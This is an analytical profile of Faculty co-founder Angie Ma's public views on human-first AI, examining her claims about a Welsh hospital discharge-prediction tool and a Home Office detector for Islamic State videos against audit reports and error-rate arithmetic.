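# Angie Ma's public views on responsible and safe AI deployment in organisations

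## Who Angie Ma is and where her views are recorded

Angie Ma is a physicist and entrepreneur who co-founded Faculty, a London company that builds artificial intelligence (AI) systems for businesses and public bodies. She argues that organisations should adopt "human-first" AI, meaning AI designed to support human decisions rather than replace them. She also wants them to treat AI as a strategic investment, not a collection of hurriedly bought tools, and to manage its risks as they go.

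### From physics to Faculty

Ma grew up in Beijing and Hong Kong and went to a British boarding school at fourteen. She told Alejandro Cremades, who hosts a podcast for company founders, that she ended up in physics partly by chance, after narrowly missing the grades for electrical engineering. After her first degree, she and some friends started a business that optimised databases for online shops. It failed quickly because, she said, the team had no idea how to work together. She tried law, disliked it, and returned to physics for a doctorate at University College London (UCL), where the future founders of the AI company DeepMind introduced her to AI and its dangers. Her research was in applied optics, on using light to detect disease.

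By the end of 2013 she wanted to leave academia. Marc Warner, a physicist who was then a research fellow at Harvard, had come across an American boot camp that prepared academics for jobs in industry. Britain had nothing like it, so she and Warner set one up in 2014 with Andy Brookes, who had led an engineering team at the investment manager BlackRock. They named the company Advanced Skills Initiative. It later traded as ASI Data Science and renamed itself Faculty in 2019.

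The fellowship lasted eight weeks. Faculty took people with doctorates or master's degrees in science and engineering, trained them in commercial data science, and placed each of them with a company for about six weeks to work on one of its projects. The company paid a fixed fee and the fellow paid nothing, which let Faculty recruit widely. At the end, the company could offer the fellow a job. Ma described this to Cremades as a "try before you buy" arrangement, attractive when few people had the skills.

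It also helped the founders start a different business. The fees gave them revenue before they had a product, and the placements presumably showed them what companies wanted from data science and could not do themselves. Work on a first product began in 2016. Ma said that having income let them raise money when they did not desperately need it and choose their investors. They raised roughly £40 million in all, including £30 million from the Apax Digital Fund in 2021, in the largest round.

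Building systems for clients then became the main activity. *AI for managers (Day 2)* (Ma and Howell, 2018), a training course at an industry conference, put the total at more than 120 commercial projects. O'Reilly's *Angie Ma* (2019), a speaker profile for the next conference in the series, put it at more than 300, across 23 sectors. Faculty now claims over 500 projects for more than 250 customers. These are the company's own counts of work delivered, and they do not show how many of the systems clients kept using.

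Faculty's customers include companies and government departments. TNW's *Sharing the AI journey* (2024) listed Siemens, BlackRock, the payments company Stripe, British Airways and the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry. UKTN's *Faculty founder* (2024) added HSBC, the business banking service Tide, the retailer John Lewis and the Ministry of Defence. Faculty has also worked for the National Health Service (NHS) and in politics, though it says it stopped political work in 2019. Tech.eu's *UK AI firm Faculty to be acquired by consulting giant Accenture* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers of general-purpose AI models, pay Faculty to check the safety of their models before release.

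Ma's role was mostly organisational, while Brookes led the technical teams. She started the fellowship, served as chief operating officer around 2018 and 2019, and was later chief people officer, the executive in charge of hiring and staff. She also trained senior managers at client organisations. Reflecting this background, she usually talks about how an organisation chooses, introduces and comes to trust an AI system, and seldom about how the system works inside.

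### The sale to Accenture

On 6 January 2026 the consulting firm Accenture announced that it would buy Faculty, and completed the purchase on 16 March. The two firms had worked together since 2023. Accenture did not disclose the price. The *Financial Times* reported that, according to two of Faculty's investors, the deal valued the company at more than $1 billion, and *Accenture swoops for UK start-up Faculty amid AI services pivot* repeated the report. Faculty's staff of more than 400 were to join Accenture, which was to offer Frontier, Faculty's software for business decisions, to its own clients.

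Warner stayed on as Faculty's chief executive and also became Accenture's chief technology officer. Ma had been a director of Faculty since its incorporation on 3 February 2014, according to her entry in the official register, Companies House's *Se Miao Angie MA*. Endole's company-data profile, *Faculty Science Limited*, still listed her among five directors in January 2026, before the purchase went through. Neither Accenture nor Faculty appears to have announced a role for her since, so "co-founder" is the only title that can safely be used for her after March 2026.

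### Five terms and a loan application

Debates about responsible AI rely on a few terms that sound alike but mean different things. A hypothetical bank can illustrate all of them. It trains a model on its past loans to score how likely each new applicant is to repay, and staff work through the applications from the highest score down.

Human oversight means that a person can check, change or reject what the system recommends. At the bank, a loan officer would review doubtful cases and have the authority to overrule the ranking. Formal authority may not be enough, because an officer who has thirty seconds for each file, or who must defend every departure from the ranking to a manager, will probably follow the model nearly always.

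Explainability is how well people can understand why the system gave a particular output. Oversight depends a good deal on it. If the officer can see that large debts pushed an applicant down the list, she can check whether the debt figure is correct, but with only a score she has to accept it or guess.

Fairness requires that a system not unjustifiably disadvantage a group of people. In *Concepts and tools for fairness, explainability, and robustness in machine learning* (2019), Ilya Feige, a colleague of Ma's at Faculty, pointed out that this is difficult for data scientists because bias can enter through the training data as well as the algorithm, and precise definitions of bias often contradict one another.

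Suppose a bank has 100 loan applicants from each of two neighbourhoods, and 80 in the first and 50 in the second would repay. A model that made no mistakes would approve 80 per cent of the first group and 50 per cent of the second. That model is perfectly fair if fairness means that everyone who would repay gets a loan, but it falls far short if fairness means equal approval rates. To bring both rates to 65 per cent, the bank would have to turn away 15 people in the first neighbourhood who would have repaid and lend to 15 in the second who would default. A better model cannot remove this conflict, because this one already makes no mistakes, so somebody at the bank has to choose between the two definitions.

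Robustness is how well a system works when its inputs differ from those used to build and test it. A model trained during years of low interest rates may rank loan applicants poorly once rates rise, because borrowers who used to manage their repayments no longer can. The software hasn't changed, and the bank may not notice the problem until borrowers default.

Governance covers the rules, roles and checks through which an organisation decides which AI to use and who is responsible for it. For the bank, this means establishing who approved the model, who chose between the definitions of fairness, who monitors the default rate, who can switch the system off, and where a rejected applicant can complain.

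Faculty groups several of these under "AI safety". *Safety from the start*, a company blog post, lists fairness, robustness, privacy and explainability. The phrase can also refer to dangers from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and Faculty checks such models for OpenAI and Anthropic. A statement about "safe AI" from anyone at the company may therefore concern either a biased loan model or the dangers from frontier AI.

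Ma rarely discusses these terms in detail in print. UKTN, a news site on British technology, headlined its January 2024 interview with her "AI should be explainable and human-first", but that is an editor's summary. The detailed definitions come from Feige and the company, so they are weak evidence of how Ma would decide a case like the one with the two neighbourhoods.

### What Ma has said in public, and in what form

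Almost all of Ma's known views on AI come from interviews. Most of the interviewers were more interested in her as a founder than in how organisations should control their systems, and asked about fundraising, family expectations and women in technology. Her remarks on deployment are usually a sentence or two within a longer account of her career.

Her conversation with Cremades, from about 2024, is the longest text. In it she describes a hospital project in some detail and discusses what company boards get wrong. The transcript is machine-made and gives her name as "Andy Maya" when Cremades introduces her. It is good evidence of her general argument, but its exact wording is unreliable.

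SheCanCode's *Spotlight Series* is a better source for Ma's wording because it is a first-person question-and-answer piece. She writes there that AI systems have to be "human-first and trusted by users", and that people who build them need to be able to empathise with those users. Entrepreneur UK's *Tales from the Trenches* (2025) is a profile that mixes direct quotations with much praise from the writer. In it, Ma says of AI that "it must only be used in a safe, connected and human-first way". Her recollection of being unsure of her direction in her early twenties appears in identical words in both pieces. She or her press office probably reused prepared answers, so agreement between the two articles should not count as independent confirmation.

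It is similarly unclear whether Ma coined her key phrases or was repeating a line that Faculty had agreed on. "Safe", "connected", "human-led" and "human-first" recur in her answers, and she plainly endorses them, but Faculty also uses "human-first" to advertise its products and "human-led" in its biography of Warner.

Other sources record less of her views. UKTN's *Why AI is a double-edged sword in an election year*, the written summary of a podcast from February 2024, quotes her a few times on hype and elections and paraphrases the rest. The Independent's video *Dr. Angie Ma on AI, leadership, and making the E2E 100 list* lasts 82 seconds and is mainly about an award. London Tech Week's speaker profile, *Dr Angie Ma*, uses promotional language, calling Faculty "a world leader in AI safety and human-first AI deployment", and doesn't include the text of a talk.

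Ma may have spoken at MIT Technology Review's EmTech Digital conference in London on 16 and 17 April 2024, where the speaker list includes an unnamed "Cofounder" of Faculty. Warner seems the least likely of the three founders, because the list gives other people in his position as "Cofounder & CEO". Ma is a reasonable guess because the press usually calls her a co-founder, but this is not enough evidence to attribute a statement from the event to her. Her latest dated interview is with Entrepreneur UK, from March 2025, and there is no known public comment by her on the sale to Accenture.

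Ma also does not appear to have published a governance framework or a technical paper on AI under her own name. Faculty counts 13 research papers on AI safety and machine learning, and credits them to the company. The closest she has come to publishing a method is the outline of a course for managers that she taught with colleagues in 2018 and again, over two days, in 2019. *AI for executives* (Ma, Sargeant and Muncke, 2019) took senior leaders through the main concepts, an inventory of their data, skills and tools, and an exercise in which they listed possible projects and scored them against four criteria. "Governance and risk management" was the last of eight points under the heading of managing a project. The published outline does not list the four criteria or describe what the instructors taught about governance, though they may well have covered it thoroughly in class.

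### Her commercial interest

Ma helped found and run a company that sells the kind of AI deployment she recommends. She was a director throughout the year to March 2025, when its turnover rose 29 per cent to £41.73 million.

Her advice shows the connection. She told Cremades that business leaders rush into buying many AI tools, get little value from them, and would do better with strategic and transformative investments. This may be right, but Faculty sells strategy advice and custom-built systems, so an organisation that took her advice would be looking for a supplier like Faculty. In the same conversation she said that about three in four executives believe their companies might go bust if they fail to scale up AI within five years. She gave no source for the figure, and a seller of AI has an obvious reason to repeat it.

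Safety is also part of Faculty's business. In *Safety from the start*, Faculty says it began the research expecting some commercial benefit in about five years, then found the techniques "profoundly helpful in doing regular AI". The bank example shows why that is plausible, because a model that keeps working when interest rates change is both safer and worth more. A company in this position has an incentive to take such problems seriously, but less incentive to dwell on safeguards that slow a project down without improving the product, or on cases where the client should not use AI at all.

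None of this makes Ma's claims false, and she knows things outside commentators don't because she has watched many organisations try to put AI to work. Her own word is enough to establish what she believes. But her figures for what Faculty's systems have achieved come from the supplier, so they need support from the hospitals, officials and journalists who saw those systems from the outside.

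## Predicting hospital discharge in Wales: AI that advises staff

In March 2024 Ma told TNW that human-first AI is "designed by humans, to augment human decision making, not to replace it". Her main example is a tool that predicts when hospital patients in Wales will go home, so staff can start arranging their care sooner. At about the same time, she described it to Alejandro Cremades as one of the unglamorous applications that do more good than the chatbots that get the attention.

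A patient who is well enough to leave hospital may still need a home carer, a place in a care home or help from relatives. If nobody has arranged this, the patient stays in a hospital bed. Audit Wales, the country's public-sector auditor, warns in *Urgent and Emergency Care* (2025) that patients whose discharge is delayed lose strength and risk falls and infections, while others wait in emergency departments for a bed.

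The podcast transcript garbles the name of Ma's client, but it is almost certainly Hywel Dda University Health Board, which runs the NHS in west Wales. Faculty's *Optimising capacity and cutting costs with our AI model* names Hywel Dda and reports nearly the same result as Ma.

### From a predicted date to a care package

The tool is part of Frontier, Faculty's decision software, which is unrelated to frontier AI. It uses information such as age, medical conditions and earlier hospital stays to estimate how long a patient will stay, according to Patient Safety Learning's *AI cure for bed blocking can predict hospital stay*. Managers can then tell social services when to expect the patient. The software also sorts patients using staff's answers to questions about each patient's needs, and hospital and community teams plan around a shared timeline, according to *Frontier Discharge Management*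 (2022), Faculty's slides about the project.

Suppose an 82-year-old woman is admitted with a broken hip and the software predicts a stay of 18 days. The ward can contact her family and ask the council for a care assessment in the first week, instead of waiting until she can walk. Doctors and nurses still decide when she is fit to leave. She, her family and the staff decide where she will go, and the council decides what care it will provide.

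This fits Ma's definition well, since a wrong date cannot by itself send anyone home, but it can still do harm. If the software predicts a 30-day stay for a woman who is ready to leave after 18 days, the ward may start planning her discharge too late. A date that is too early can waste staff time. Audit Wales found social care staff repeatedly reassessing patients whom wards had referred too soon.

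In its 2022 slides, Faculty reported that its tool accurately predicted length of stay on admission for 80 per cent of inpatients. It said the tool could also identify 73 per cent of those who would stay 21 days or more, so it would miss about 27 per cent of the patients who probably need early planning most. For these long stays, Faculty claimed a 10 per cent improvement in accuracy over using the ward's median stay. Faculty did not say how close a prediction had to be to count as accurate.

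### What Ma's figures mean

Ma told Cremades that patients who don't need to be in hospital occupy about a third of beds in Wales. She said the tool cut the number of beds occupied this way by 35 per cent at the hospitals using it, and that this saved "forty millions", as the transcript puts it.

The 35 per cent reduction applies to blocked beds, not to all beds. If 100 of a hospital's 300 beds are blocked, a 35 per cent reduction frees 35 beds, or about 12 per cent of the total. That would still be a large gain for a hospital to make without building anything.

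Faculty claims slightly less, a 32 per cent reduction in avoidable delays in the 12 months after rollout, which it says freed about 85 beds and was worth £12.5 million a year. It gives neither the starting number nor the exact dates. If 85 beds represent a 32 per cent reduction, the number of blocked beds would have fallen from roughly 266 to 181. The financial figure is the 85 beds multiplied by 365 days and £400 a day. Faculty says this is not a cash saving, because the health board kept the beds open for other patients. Ma called it a saving without that qualification.

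Her £40 million is probably a transcription error. At Faculty's prices, a 35 per cent reduction would be worth just under £14 million, and "fourteen" is easily misheard as "forty". A saving of £40 million is also implausible because it would mean delays had been costing Hywel Dda about £114 million a year. Audit Wales put the cost of all the health board's delayed discharges in 2024–25 at £27.7 million, even using a higher price of £500 a day.

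The claim about a third of beds, for which Ma gave no source, also looks high. In April 2025 delayed patients took up 15.4 per cent of beds across Wales and 22 per cent in Hywel Dda, and every health board was below 30 per cent. Ma made the claim about a year earlier, and she may have had a broader measure in mind, since these counts leave out the first 48 hours of each delay.

### Whether the tool caused the improvement

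Faculty's before-and-after figure does not show what would have happened without the tool. Several other factors may also have affected the result, and Faculty acknowledges this possibility.

The health board was changing how its wards worked at the same time. NWSSP Audit and Assurance Services' *Transforming Urgent & Emergency Care* (2024), an internal audit, describes a programme that began in February 2023 and included Frontier, daily team reviews of patients, and efforts to eliminate days on which nothing moved a patient closer to leaving. In Faculty's *Presenting the opportunities of operational AI to Life Sciences Hub Wales* (2024), the head of that government-funded body likewise credits the predicted dates "alongside a programme of change management work". Withybush Hospital also closed six wards in August 2023 after weak concrete was discovered, and the last reopened in March 2024.

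Home care also became easier to get in much of the region. Audit Wales reports that in Carmarthenshire, the hours of home care without a provider fell from 1,061 per 100,000 people in February 2023 to 210 in April 2025. In Pembrokeshire, they fell from 739 to 345. More carers would have shortened hospital stays even without the software.

Faculty's own forecast is another reason for caution. In 2022 the company expected the tool to save 3,000 bed days a year, whereas freeing 85 beds for a year amounts to about 31,000. It seems more likely that much of the improvement had other causes than that the tool did ten times better than expected, although the forecast may have been deliberately conservative.

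Outsiders cannot easily check the starting point, because the Welsh Government did not formally report delayed discharges between March 2020 and March 2023. The internal auditors saw delays fall from February 2023 into early 2024. But Audit Wales counted an average of 221 delayed patients a month between April 2023 and April 2025, with 223 at the end, and concluded that the number had "not significantly reduced". Hywel Dda's rate fell to the Welsh average in the summer of 2024, then rose to the second highest in the country. There may have been a real improvement that did not last.

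Some evidence favours the tool. The health board cancelled 91 planned admissions for lack of a bed in 2024–25, down from 150 two years earlier, and nurses quoted by Patient Safety Learning said the tool had "revolutionised" their ability to discharge patients on time. Audit Wales was reviewing the whole discharge system, so its findings are not an assessment of Frontier itself.

Many delays would remain even if the predictions were perfect. In April 2025 the most common cause of delay in Hywel Dda was waiting for a new home care package to start. Audit Wales' *Discharge Planning Progress Update* (2025) attributes only about 26 per cent of delays to discharge planning within the health board, which is where knowing the likely discharge date sooner should help most.

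A better test would have introduced the new routines on every ward but the predictions on only some wards at first, then compared the two groups. Neither Faculty nor the health board appears to have published such a comparison. The tool may well have helped, but the public evidence doesn't show how much of the 32 or 35 per cent is due to it.

### Reasons and error rates

For this tool, explainability would mean giving staff reasons they can check. If a nurse could see that the tool predicted a short stay because the patient had recovered quickly two years ago, the nurse could point out that the patient's husband, who looked after her then, has since died. Giving a range would also help, because staff would plan differently for "between 10 and 25 days" than for "day 18".

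Fairness would require comparing errors across groups of patients, because an average can hide a serious failure in one group. Suppose the tool is right for 80 per cent of 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have a learning disability. It could be right for 779 of the other 950 patients but wrong for 29 of the 50 with a learning disability.

Past delays could also distort the predictions. A model trained on when patients left, rather than when they were fit to leave, will reproduce the delays in its predictions. In April 2025 Ceredigion had almost five times as many unfilled hours of home care per person as Carmarthenshire. Such a model might predict longer stays for Ceredigion patients, which would lead staff to book their care later and keep the delays going. Faculty has not said publicly how it dealt with this.

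A different model, trained on Welsh data, predicts how long people with learning disabilities will stay in hospital. According to Digital Health's *AI predicts hospital stay lengths for people with learning disabilities* (2025), researchers are now applying it to English hospital data to see whether the same patterns hold, and want to include a more diverse group of over 20,000 patients.

Ma discusses neither explainability nor fairness in her account of the Welsh tool. The UKTN interview with "explainable" in its headline is paywalled, and its free opening does not quote her. She says Faculty worked closely with frontline medical staff, which may have exposed some problems with explainability or fairness, but this does not replace publishing error rates.

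### Whether staff catch the errors

Ma's definition depends on staff noticing a bad prediction and acting on it. Johann Laux, who studies human oversight at Oxford, is wary of assuming they will. In a February 2026 podcast from the Oxford Internet Institute, he summarised research showing that people may rely on automated systems too much, too little, or only when the output matches what they already believe. He added that people trust a system more when they hear that a human is overseeing it, but this trust is misplaced if the overseer is ineffective.

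Too much reliance on a predicted discharge date would be hard to spot. Suppose the software predicts day 12, but the patient is ready on day 8. If the ward has booked her care for day 12, she leaves on day 12 and the prediction looks correct.

The records from Hywel Dda suggest that staff more often used the system too little. In March 2024 the internal auditors looked at 55 patients on 11 wards and found that many of the discharge dates on ward whiteboards did not match those in Frontier. Some staff may have been correcting the software, as Ma would want, while others may have ignored it. The auditors treated the differences as poor record-keeping and recommended that staff update Frontier to match the whiteboards.

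A follow-up in October 2024 found similar problems. Hywel Dda University Health Board's *Urgent and Emergency Care Discharge Management Update* (2025) reports that four of the 50 patients whose records the auditors examined closely had no expected discharge date. Seven had no discharge pathway, the category that shows what support a patient will need, and another 15 had one that did not seem to fit their condition. The health board has since introduced monthly checks and says the records are improving.

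The best reply to Laux is that errors in a predicted discharge date are fairly easy to notice and correct. Staff see the patient every day, several professions discuss her case, and anyone can change the date. Faculty also reported that staff had little confidence in their own estimated dates and often left discharge planning until late in a patient's stay, so an imperfect prediction with imperfect checking could still be an improvement.

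Ali Shah, who leads Accenture's responsible AI practice, argued more broadly on the same podcast that organisations should work out in advance how a system might fail, train the people who oversee it, and give them AI tools that warn of trouble. He also conceded that over-reliance is not easy to solve. He was speaking shortly before Accenture completed its purchase of Faculty.

Hywel Dda could find out how often its staff overrule the software, and whether they are right to, by recording for each patient the software's first prediction, any date staff put in its place, and the day doctors judged the patient fit to leave. Without such a record, nobody knows whether the software does "augment" staff, as its designers intended.

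### Ma's advice to boards

In early 2024, Ma's main advice to company boards was to make a few strategic investments rather than many hurried purchases. "There is a risk of getting caught up in the hype cycle," she told UKTN. She told Cremades that AI used to interest mainly technology chiefs but had become the first topic in the boardroom, where leaders were often unsure what to do with it. She also wanted leaders to reduce the risks while pursuing the benefits.

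Hywel Dda's experience supports her warning about having too many tools. By 2024 its staff were recording discharge plans in Frontier, in a separate nursing record, on whiteboards and on paper. Hywel Dda University Health Board's *Patient Flow and eObservations Full Business Case* (2024) described information as still "siloed" and proposed a new system costing about £8.5 million over seven years. The board expected shorter stays alone to save between £3.4 million and £6.7 million a year. It signed a contract with another supplier, Alcidion, in February 2025. The board's *Update on Patient Flow rollout* lists discharge planning among the functions that went live that December.

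Yet in April 2025 the health board also awarded Faculty £62,742 for its discharge platform, after receiving a single tender (NHS Wales Shared Services Partnership, *Discharge Management Decision Intelligence Platform*, 2025). It is unclear whether Frontier is still in use. Ma's main example of worthwhile AI therefore became one of several overlapping systems. Choosing it carefully at the start would not have prevented that, because somebody also had to decide how it would fit with the others and when to retire it.

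Her advice to weigh risks against benefits is sensible but thin. All her figures for the Welsh tool measure benefits, in beds and money. A board would also want to know whether patients were leaving too early or going to the wrong place. A committee of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, warned in *Inappropriate care and antiquated technology hurting NHS patients in Wales* (2025) that the pressure to free beds was sending people to care homes "temporarily" without rehabilitation, and that many never returned home. In Hywel Dda, complaints and other concerns about discharge rose from 164 in 2023 to 203 in 2024, although reported unexpected admissions and readmissions in unscheduled care fell from 33 to 23. Nothing connects either change to Frontier, but a board would need figures like these to weigh the tool's risks against the beds it frees.

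Ma also does not say who should do the weighing, who answers for a harmful prediction, who audits the system, or who can switch it off. When this is unclear, the person nearest the failure can take the blame for a badly designed system, which Laux calls a "moral crumple zone", a term borrowed from the researcher Madeleine Elish. On a ward, that person would probably be the nurse who relied on the predicted discharge date.

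Hywel Dda University Health Board was still working on these questions more than three years after it began using Frontier. Its *Review of Organisational Artificial Intelligence (AI) Readiness* (2026) includes an assessment by the consultancy CGI. Like Ma, CGI recommended concentrating on a small number of valuable uses. It found that the health board had clinical sign-off for AI systems, data protection assessments and an ethics panel, but did not yet have an AI policy. CGI recommended a governance board to oversee all its AI, regular expert audits for problems such as bias, a plan for system failures, and a safe way of phasing systems out.

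## Extremist propaganda and election deepfakes: AI and political content

Faculty, then called ASI Data Science, worked with the Home Office to build software that detects terrorist propaganda in online videos, and Ma still cites it as proof of what the company can do. Such software has to clear nearly all videos without human review because nobody can watch everything uploaded to the internet, whereas a nurse can check a predicted discharge date against the patient.

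### A detector for Islamic State videos

Ma told Entrepreneur UK in March 2025 that Faculty's AI could "detect and remove extremist content within two hours", proving wrong the tech giants who "said it couldn't be done". The writer also reports, in paraphrase, that the tool had a 94 per cent success rate and few false alarms.

In February 2018, the Home Office said in *New technology revealed to help fight terrorist content online* that the tool could detect 94 per cent of Islamic State propaganda "with 99.995% accuracy". The government had paid £600,000 for it, according to Channel 4's *The government is fighting ISIS online but could it censor journalists*. Ma was chief operating officer at the time, according to BusinessCloud's *New tech to block Islamic State terror content* (2018). John Gibson, who ran the consulting business, led the team that built the tool.

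The team trained the software on more than 1,000 Islamic State videos. Faculty's *Lesson 01 Home Office*, a later account of the project, describes a model that combined many clues from each video, such as its songs, its imagery, and a transcript of its speech. The model used no information about who had uploaded the video. Processing a video took about as long as playing it.

The two hours in Ma's account were a government deadline, not a test result. Theresa May, then prime minister, demanded that technology companies take down new propaganda within two hours of its release, because Home Office research had found that most links to it spread in that time. The detector could flag a ten-minute video in about ten minutes, but removing it was up to the platform. The tool also looked for a narrower range of material than "extremist content" suggests. Gibson told Channel 4 that the team had concentrated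 on official or semi-official videos from Islamic State's own media agencies.

Ma's claim about the technology giants is partly right. Faculty quotes Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, saying in February 2017 that reviewers who got 99 per cent of decisions right would still make millions of errors. Matt Collins, then a senior counter-terrorism official at the Home Office, recalls that the companies were "still working to manual checks". But YouTube's engineers told the Home Office what error rate they would accept, which suggests they thought the job was very hard rather than impossible. By the time the government unveiled the detector, many of the major companies had built their own. The Home Office acknowledged this in its announcement and aimed the new tool at smaller platforms.

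### Why a small error rate can produce many wrong flags

The detector flags 94 per cent of propaganda videos (its detection rate) and mistakenly flags 0.005 per cent of other videos, or one in 20,000 (its false-alarm rate).

If a site received one million uploads and 100 of them were propaganda (an illustrative number), the developers' figures imply that the software would flag 94 of the 100. It would also flag 0.005 per cent of the other 999,900, or about 50 innocent videos. About 65 per cent of the roughly 144 flags would therefore be correct.

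If only 10 of the million videos are propaganda, the software catches about nine of them and still wrongly flags about 50 others, so only about 16 per cent of its flags are right. The software is as good as before, but there is less propaganda for it to find.

A platform can therefore learn very little from the "99.995% accuracy" in the announcement. With 10 propaganda videos in a million, a program that never flagged anything would have a higher accuracy, 99.999%.

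Journalists noticed the problem at once. Techdirt's *UK's New 'Extremist Content' Filter Will Probably Just End Up Clogged* (2018) repeated a calculation by the technology site The Register that used the same 100 videos in a million. The Home Office had said only 50 videos in a million would need human review, but it and the company later admitted to Channel 4 that this was wrong. Fifty is the number of false alarms, and reviewers can find those only by checking the correct flags too.

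The evidence for the false-alarm rate is fairly good, and better than the before-and-after figures for the Welsh hospital tool. According to Faculty, the team spent several weeks downloading the first few thousand videos uploaded each hour, and ran hundreds of thousands of them through the model. The Home Office's chief scientific adviser approved the method. But false alarms are so rare that the team had few to count. If the sample was 200,000 videos, the published rate is based on about ten false alarms, and the true rate could easily be half or nearly twice the published one.

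A more serious weakness is that most videos in a random sample are ones nobody would mistake for propaganda. The difficult cases are news reports from Syria, Islamic prayers and researchers' footage. Eliot Higgins, who founded the investigative website Bellingcat, told Channel 4 that YouTube's own software had deleted his videos as extremist. Gibson said his team had trained the model hard to avoid such mistakes, but he did not know whether it flagged such material more often.

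The tool could wrongly flag one kind of video far more often than others without affecting the average much. If 2,000 of the million uploads were about the war in Syria, and 40 of the 50 false alarms fell on them, their false-alarm rate would be 2 per cent, or 400 times the published figure. Faculty has since written that the tool "could tell the difference" between propaganda and legitimate prayer videos or news coverage, but it gives no separate error rate for prayer videos or for news.

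### Who decided what to remove

In *UK Government announces tool to detect and block extremist videos*, the security writer Graham Cluley reports that the company said a person would decide what to do about anything the software flagged. By that description, the tool was human-first in Ma's sense, because it advised a moderator. But the Home Office said platforms could build the tool into their upload process so that most propaganda "is stopped before it ever reaches the internet". Both accounts could be true if a platform held back each flagged video until someone had watched it, but any innocent videos that were flagged would then have to wait too. Each platform would presumably have decided for itself whether to do this.

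Faculty calculated that a site with five million uploads a day, YouTube's volume at the time, would get 250 false alarms a day, few enough for one moderator to check. Over an eight-hour shift, that moderator would have less than two minutes for each video, even without reviewing any real propaganda. Higgins told Channel 4 that distinguishing between some Syrian groups takes people who understand the situation on the ground. A moderator without that knowledge, and with so little time, would probably accept the software's decision most of the time.

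Human review also catches only false positives. Moderators can release a news report that the software has wrongly flagged, but they never see the six in every hundred propaganda videos that it misses.

People whose videos were removed would have needed a way to object. Jim Killock, director of the Open Rights Group, a digital rights campaign group, asked who would review mistakes and doubted that a small company could manage it. Techdirt quotes him arguing that if the government wanted people to use its tool, it should review the errors itself and ensure an independent appeals process. The Home Office's announcement did not mention appeals. Ma's summary, "detect and remove", mentions neither the moderator nor the person who uploaded the video.

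### Evasion and adoption

*Wired* wrote in 2018 that Islamic State could evade the tool. Robustness to unfamiliar inputs is harder to achieve here than in a hospital or a bank, because propagandists have a strong reason to adapt to defeat a model, which patients and borrowers do not usually do. The 94 per cent figure came from before the launch, when the videos' makers had no reason to work around this detector, so it may overstate how well the tool would have done a year later.

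Neither Ma nor Faculty appears to have replied to *Wired* directly. The closest to a reply is from Tom Drew, who led the project at the Home Office and later joined Faculty. He argues in Faculty's account that because the model classifies what the speakers say, they can avoid detection only by changing their message, which would itself be a victory. This is plausible, but only a test on videos made after the launch could confirm it, and neither the Home Office nor Faculty seems to have published one.

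The propaganda did change, though not necessarily because of the detector. Faculty's *Memes and Daesh propaganda* (2020) says that Islamic State's supporters began to make more of the material themselves as the group lost territory. The company described this content as quick to produce and disposable, and so harder to detect than the polished official videos. It said it had found consistent signals in supporters' posts and could use them to build new models. But it said any such system must be "ethical and explainable", with every classification traceable to predetermined rules, and would need more human scrutiny. This position is more cautious than Ma's in 2025, and hard to reconcile with the 2018 detector, which Faculty says worked by learning "the relationships between the relationships" among a video's features.

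In 2019 the *Financial Times* reported that no company had adopted the tool, although the Home Office was offering it for free. The lack of adoption matters more than the doubts about evasion, because the tool can't remove anything unless platforms use it. Faculty says the Home Office made it free to "a host of smaller social media platforms", but does not name one that used it. Ma does not appear to have addressed the report.

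False alarms are unlikely to be the main reason. A small site with 10,000 uploads a day would get about one false alarm every two days. If Islamic State's supporters favoured the site and 10 of those uploads were propaganda, about 95 per cent of the flags would be right. The Home Office had therefore chosen sensible targets. It counted more than 400 platforms that the group's supporters had used in 2017, including 145 that were new to its figures in the second half of the year.

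Small companies may have lacked people who could judge the flagged videos, or may not have wanted responsibility for the mistakes. The law did not require them to use the tool, though Amber Rudd, the home secretary, would not rule out making it compulsory. The campaign group medConfidential complained that the Home Office had got its result "by ignoring any real world requirements that made things harder". This seems unfair to the engineers, who worked to an error rate that YouTube had set, although YouTube was not the intended customer. Faculty draws the lesson that even flawless technology will go unused if it does not fit the workplace. By that standard, the project fell short with the platforms it was meant for.

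In its defence, Faculty says the detector changed the argument with the large companies. Collins says showing them a working model turned a policy dispute into a technical conversation. Drew says international partners told him it had "really shifted the needle". Faculty points out that, in the year after the release, Facebook was taking down 99 per cent of terrorist content within 24 hours.

A working prototype quite plausibly strengthened the government's position. But Collins and Drew were assessing their own project, and Facebook was using its own technology, so nobody can say how much of the improvement was due to Faculty. The benefit to Faculty is clearer, since Ma recalls "serious people in government" recommending the company to their colleagues.

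Any influence on the platforms may not have lasted. A witness has since told a UK parliamentary committee that, over about five years, platforms had largely stopped looking for terrorist content, and had dismissed many of their teams and switched off tools. If that is right, the main obstacle now is companies' willingness to do the work, and proving that it can be done does little to change that.

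### Deepfakes and voters

In February 2024, at the start of a year in which much of the world was due to vote, Ma told UKTN that it was "right for the public and people to be concerned" about AI's role in democracy. UKTN paraphrased her as accepting that deepfakes (AI-made recordings or images that show real people saying or doing things they never said or did) were a threat. She also saw an "opportunity" for AI to improve education in the democratic process.

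UKTN's summary gives no example of what Ma had in mind. A chatbot could, for instance, explain to a first-time voter how each party's housing policy would affect her rent. That might be very useful, but the voter would have little way to tell whether it had described one party more favourably than another.

The summary also does not include a proposal for dealing with deepfakes. Automatic detection would have the same problem as the propaganda tool, because if most clips of politicians are genuine, even a good detector may produce more false alarms than correct ones. A platform that labelled a real recording of a candidate as fake in the last week of a campaign could do as much damage as one that missed a forgery. The Home Office has since helped lead a Deepfake Detection Challenge to develop and evaluate such tools, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*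 (2025).

### Vote Leave and the end of political work

Deepfakes and voter education also don't cover the kind of political AI that Ma's company had sold. Vote Leave, the official campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, paid the company £114,000 for services during the 2016 referendum. Dominic Cummings, who directed the campaign, hired the company for data modelling, according to The Week's *Vote Leave’s AI firm handed government contracts worth £3m*. Ben Warner, the brother of Ma's co-founder Marc Warner, was the architect of the campaign's data and marketing strategy, according to LSE's *Ben Warner*.

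Campaigns usually use data modelling to work out which voters they might persuade and where to spend their money. This doesn't require false statements, so a rule against deepfakes would not cover it. People may still object to a campaign using software to decide which voters see which message, particularly if the voters do not know. Ma does not say where she stands on this in her published remarks on democracy.

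Faculty says it stopped political work in 2019. According to UKTN, Ma said it did so because the media attention after the referendum was "distracting" the company from its core work.

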